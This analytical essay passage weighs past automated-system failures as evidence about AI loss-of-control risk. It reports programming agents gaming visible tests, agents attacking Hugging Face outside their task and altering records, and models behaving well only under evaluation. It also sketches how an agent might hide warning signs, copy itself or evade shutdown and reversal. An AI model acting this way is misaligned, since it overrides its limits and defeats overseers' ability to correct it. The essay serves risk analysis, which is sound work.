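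Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 later studies of models released up to mid-2025. They looked at eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of the probability. Most of the properties had some support, but no study gave strong grounds for expecting the same behavior in real use. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to get such evidence for the most dangerous properties, because they would have to let the dangerous behavior happen. This is the extrapolator's circle again, and it leaves analogies with the modest role of showing that a possibility deserves investigation, even when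 they can't show that it is likely.

### Systems that people rarely count

Social media feeds and flash crashes became famous because something went wrong. Spam filters also learn from measured behavior, and they sort mail for enormous numbers of people while senders adapt to every change. Banks use similar software to block suspicious card payments. Both make mistakes, but few people cite them as warnings about advanced AI or as reasons for confidence in it.

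Leaving such systems out can remove most of the evidence's force. Suppose the figures for institutions mean that a company has a 0.9 chance of keeping a given harmful but profitable system running if the claim is true, and a 0.3 chance if it is false. If a critic looks through five such systems and reports only the worst, the chance of finding at least one that stayed in use is nearly 1 if the claim is true and 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, if it is false. The critic's example should then raise belief in the claim from 30% to only 34%, while a system chosen at random that stayed in use should raise it to 56%.

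A full count would be much more informative. Assuming the five decisions were independent, belief should rise to about 83% if companies had kept four of the five systems running, and fall below 1% if they had kept only one. Nobody seems to have made such a count for recommenders and trading programs. It would have to include the systems that companies quietly repaired or withdrew, which outsiders may never have heard of.

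Successful systems also help to identify what causes the failures. Like feeds, spam filters are opaque, run at large scale and have a measurable target, so those features are evidently not enough to produce the harm. One likely difference is who a mistake harms. An email provider whose filter loses important messages annoys its own customers, and a bank that misses a fraud often has to bear the loss. When a feed makes politics angrier, much of the harm falls on people who can't punish the company by leaving. If this explanation is right, agents that work for one customer and harm only that customer should be easier to correct than agents whose mistakes harm others.

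Quiet trading days should be counted as well. The United States had roughly 4,100 trading days between the crash of May 2010 and October 2026, and very few brought anything like that crash. This is good evidence that automated markets usually work, but it would be much weaker reassurance about a failure that nobody could reverse. If such a failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on any given day, the chance of at least one in a year of 252 trading days would be about 22%, and every day before the first failure would look safe.

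Selection affects researchers too. Shah would not simply defer to people who had studied recommenders and still thought them harmful because, as far as he could tell, bad arguments had drawn all of them to the subject. The same suspicion could apply to people who study dangerous AI. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence on debates about AI safety, and acknowledge that striking results probably get more attention than null ones. They argue that this strengthens their main finding, since even a sample tilted towards alarming results supported only a weak judgment. This argument supports the word "weakly", but a more representative sample might have given them less reason to say "plausible".

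### Whether capability makes a flawed target worse

One argument that the older failures will grow is that a stronger system finds more of the gaps between its target and what its designers want. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete targets, the harm comes from optimizing the target too far, and a more capable system can optimize it further. Hadshar cites a 2022 experiment in which more capable agents, when given a faulty goal, strayed further from the intended one. Sometimes a small increase in capability caused a sudden shift, so tests on slightly weaker agents would have given little warning.

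The opposing argument is that a capable system understands what people mean. A language model can read an instruction and infer its purpose, whereas a ranking model can't work out that a user who clicks on an insulting post would prefer not to see more of them, unless the score includes that preference. If agents act on that understanding, the older cases are too alarming as evidence about them, because the older systems could act only on the score.

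Recent tests of programming agents give some support to each side. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each required feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions also required. For a database, a visible test might group records, and a hidden one might combine two tables and group the result. The researchers treated the gap between the two pass rates as a measure of how far an agent had passed the visible tests without doing the job.

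All the models passed nearly all of the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. The gap also grew with the length of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings the gap widened.

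Part of this gap probably reflects a lack of skill. A weak agent that tries to build a database but can't make its parts fit together would get the same score as an agent that never tried. Strong models may therefore score higher because they are better programmers, even if they are no more faithful to the instructions. Some of the cheating was unmistakable, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. Counting only cases like that would better test the argument about intent.

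Both sides could be right if people give stronger agents longer tasks. Suppose an old model has a gap of 20 points on a program of 10,000 lines and a new model has a gap of 10, so a company gives the new model programs of 100,000 lines. If the gap then grows by 27 points, as in the worst tenth of Zhao and colleagues' runs, it reaches 37. The new model is better at any given length, but the company's software is still worse than its visible tests suggest.

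Other comparisons show no general trend. *EvilGenie* (2025), another test of cheating by programming agents, found no significant change over time across all the models. Cheating fell as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate on ambiguous problems, though there were only nine of these. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about scale from such figures, because the models differ in training and in the tasks they faced. It does report a closer comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning. The original exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, and the retrained version did so in 13.9%. A model's training may therefore affect how often it cheats more than its capability does.

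An agent can understand an instruction and still disobey it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 wrote that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. The argument from understanding therefore works only if training makes agents act on what they understand, and rewarding agents for high scores can work against that.

Even perfect understanding would not prevent failures between agents. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco on which competing AI systems make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, prices rise, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty, even though each system serves its user faithfully. Trivedi and colleagues argue that greater capability makes this worse,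 because the more thoroughly a system exploits a pattern, the more reason everyone else has to change their behavior, and the sooner the pattern disappears. More capable systems might also be better at negotiating a truce, but they reply that nobody should expect cooperation to emerge by itself when the agents are anonymous or a company can replace them at will.

### Whether past remedies would work on an agent that expects them

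People have limited the damage from trading programs by halting and reversing trades, and have used regulation and lawsuits against social media companies. None of the programs took these remedies into account, but a more capable agent might expect them and prepare.

Halting trading already works less well when investors expect a circuit breaker and sell before it triggers. An agent that expected its operators to switch it off at the first sign of trouble would have a reason to hide the signs or finish the harmful part of its plan early. It might also copy itself to another computer, if it could. Operators can make copying harder by giving the agent no access to outside machines. As long as that barrier holds, it works regardless of what the agent expects.

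Reversing trades depends on conditions that agents could remove. An exchange can cancel a trade because it has a reliable record of it and authority over both accounts, and because the harm consists of entries in a ledger. If an agent can alter the record of its actions, investigators may not know what to reverse. Even with a perfect record, they could not make people forget a secret the agent had published.

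Lessons about regulation should carry over better, because regulation applies to companies, and companies have always anticipated rules. Regulators of AI companies can plan for evasion, as the lawyers who wrote the Meta settlement did. Rules that depend on test results pose an extra difficulty, since an agent might behave well only during tests. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which language models did something like this, appearing cooperative when evaluated and pursuing other objectives otherwise. Limits on what an agent can access or spend don't depend on its honesty in the same way. Uuk and colleagues also recommend monitoring after release, but warn that the worst incidents might be impossible to detect in time or to recover from.

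A good reply is that an agent could defeat these remedies only if developers had left its tendencies uncorrected along the way. Weaker agents would probably attempt the same things clumsily, as the July agents did when they made small, obvious changes to their records. Ordinary remedies work on weak agents, so developers would have several chances to fix the problem before an agent could resist.

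The strength of this reply depends on whether the chances to fix the problem are independent. Suppose that five generations of agents show warning signs, and developers have a 50% chance of noticing and truly fixing the problem each time. The chance that they miss all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose instead that half of developers are careful and fix the problem 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and fix it 10% of the time. The average is still 50%, but the chance that all five warnings go uncorrected is about 30%, almost entirely because careless developers miss all five 59% of the time.

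The history of feeds bears on the argument about power because companies repeatedly postponed repairs, which makes careless AI developers seem more likely. It can't show whether an agent would want to resist correction. If an agent did, a repair would have to remove the tendency to resist and not only its visible signs. Training that punishes only the attempts developers catch may favor ones that are harder to detect.

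Repair may also become less likely from one generation to the next. Trivedi and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma: by the time a technology's harms are undeniable, people depend on it and it is hard to correct. They use this to answer critics who want to wait for proof of catastrophic failure. They overstate their case when they say that recommenders have measurably increased polarization, but the dilemma doesn't depend on that claim. A company can withdraw an experimental agent in an afternoon, but if hospitals and banks have built their work around it, switching it off would cause harm even if the agent didn't resist.
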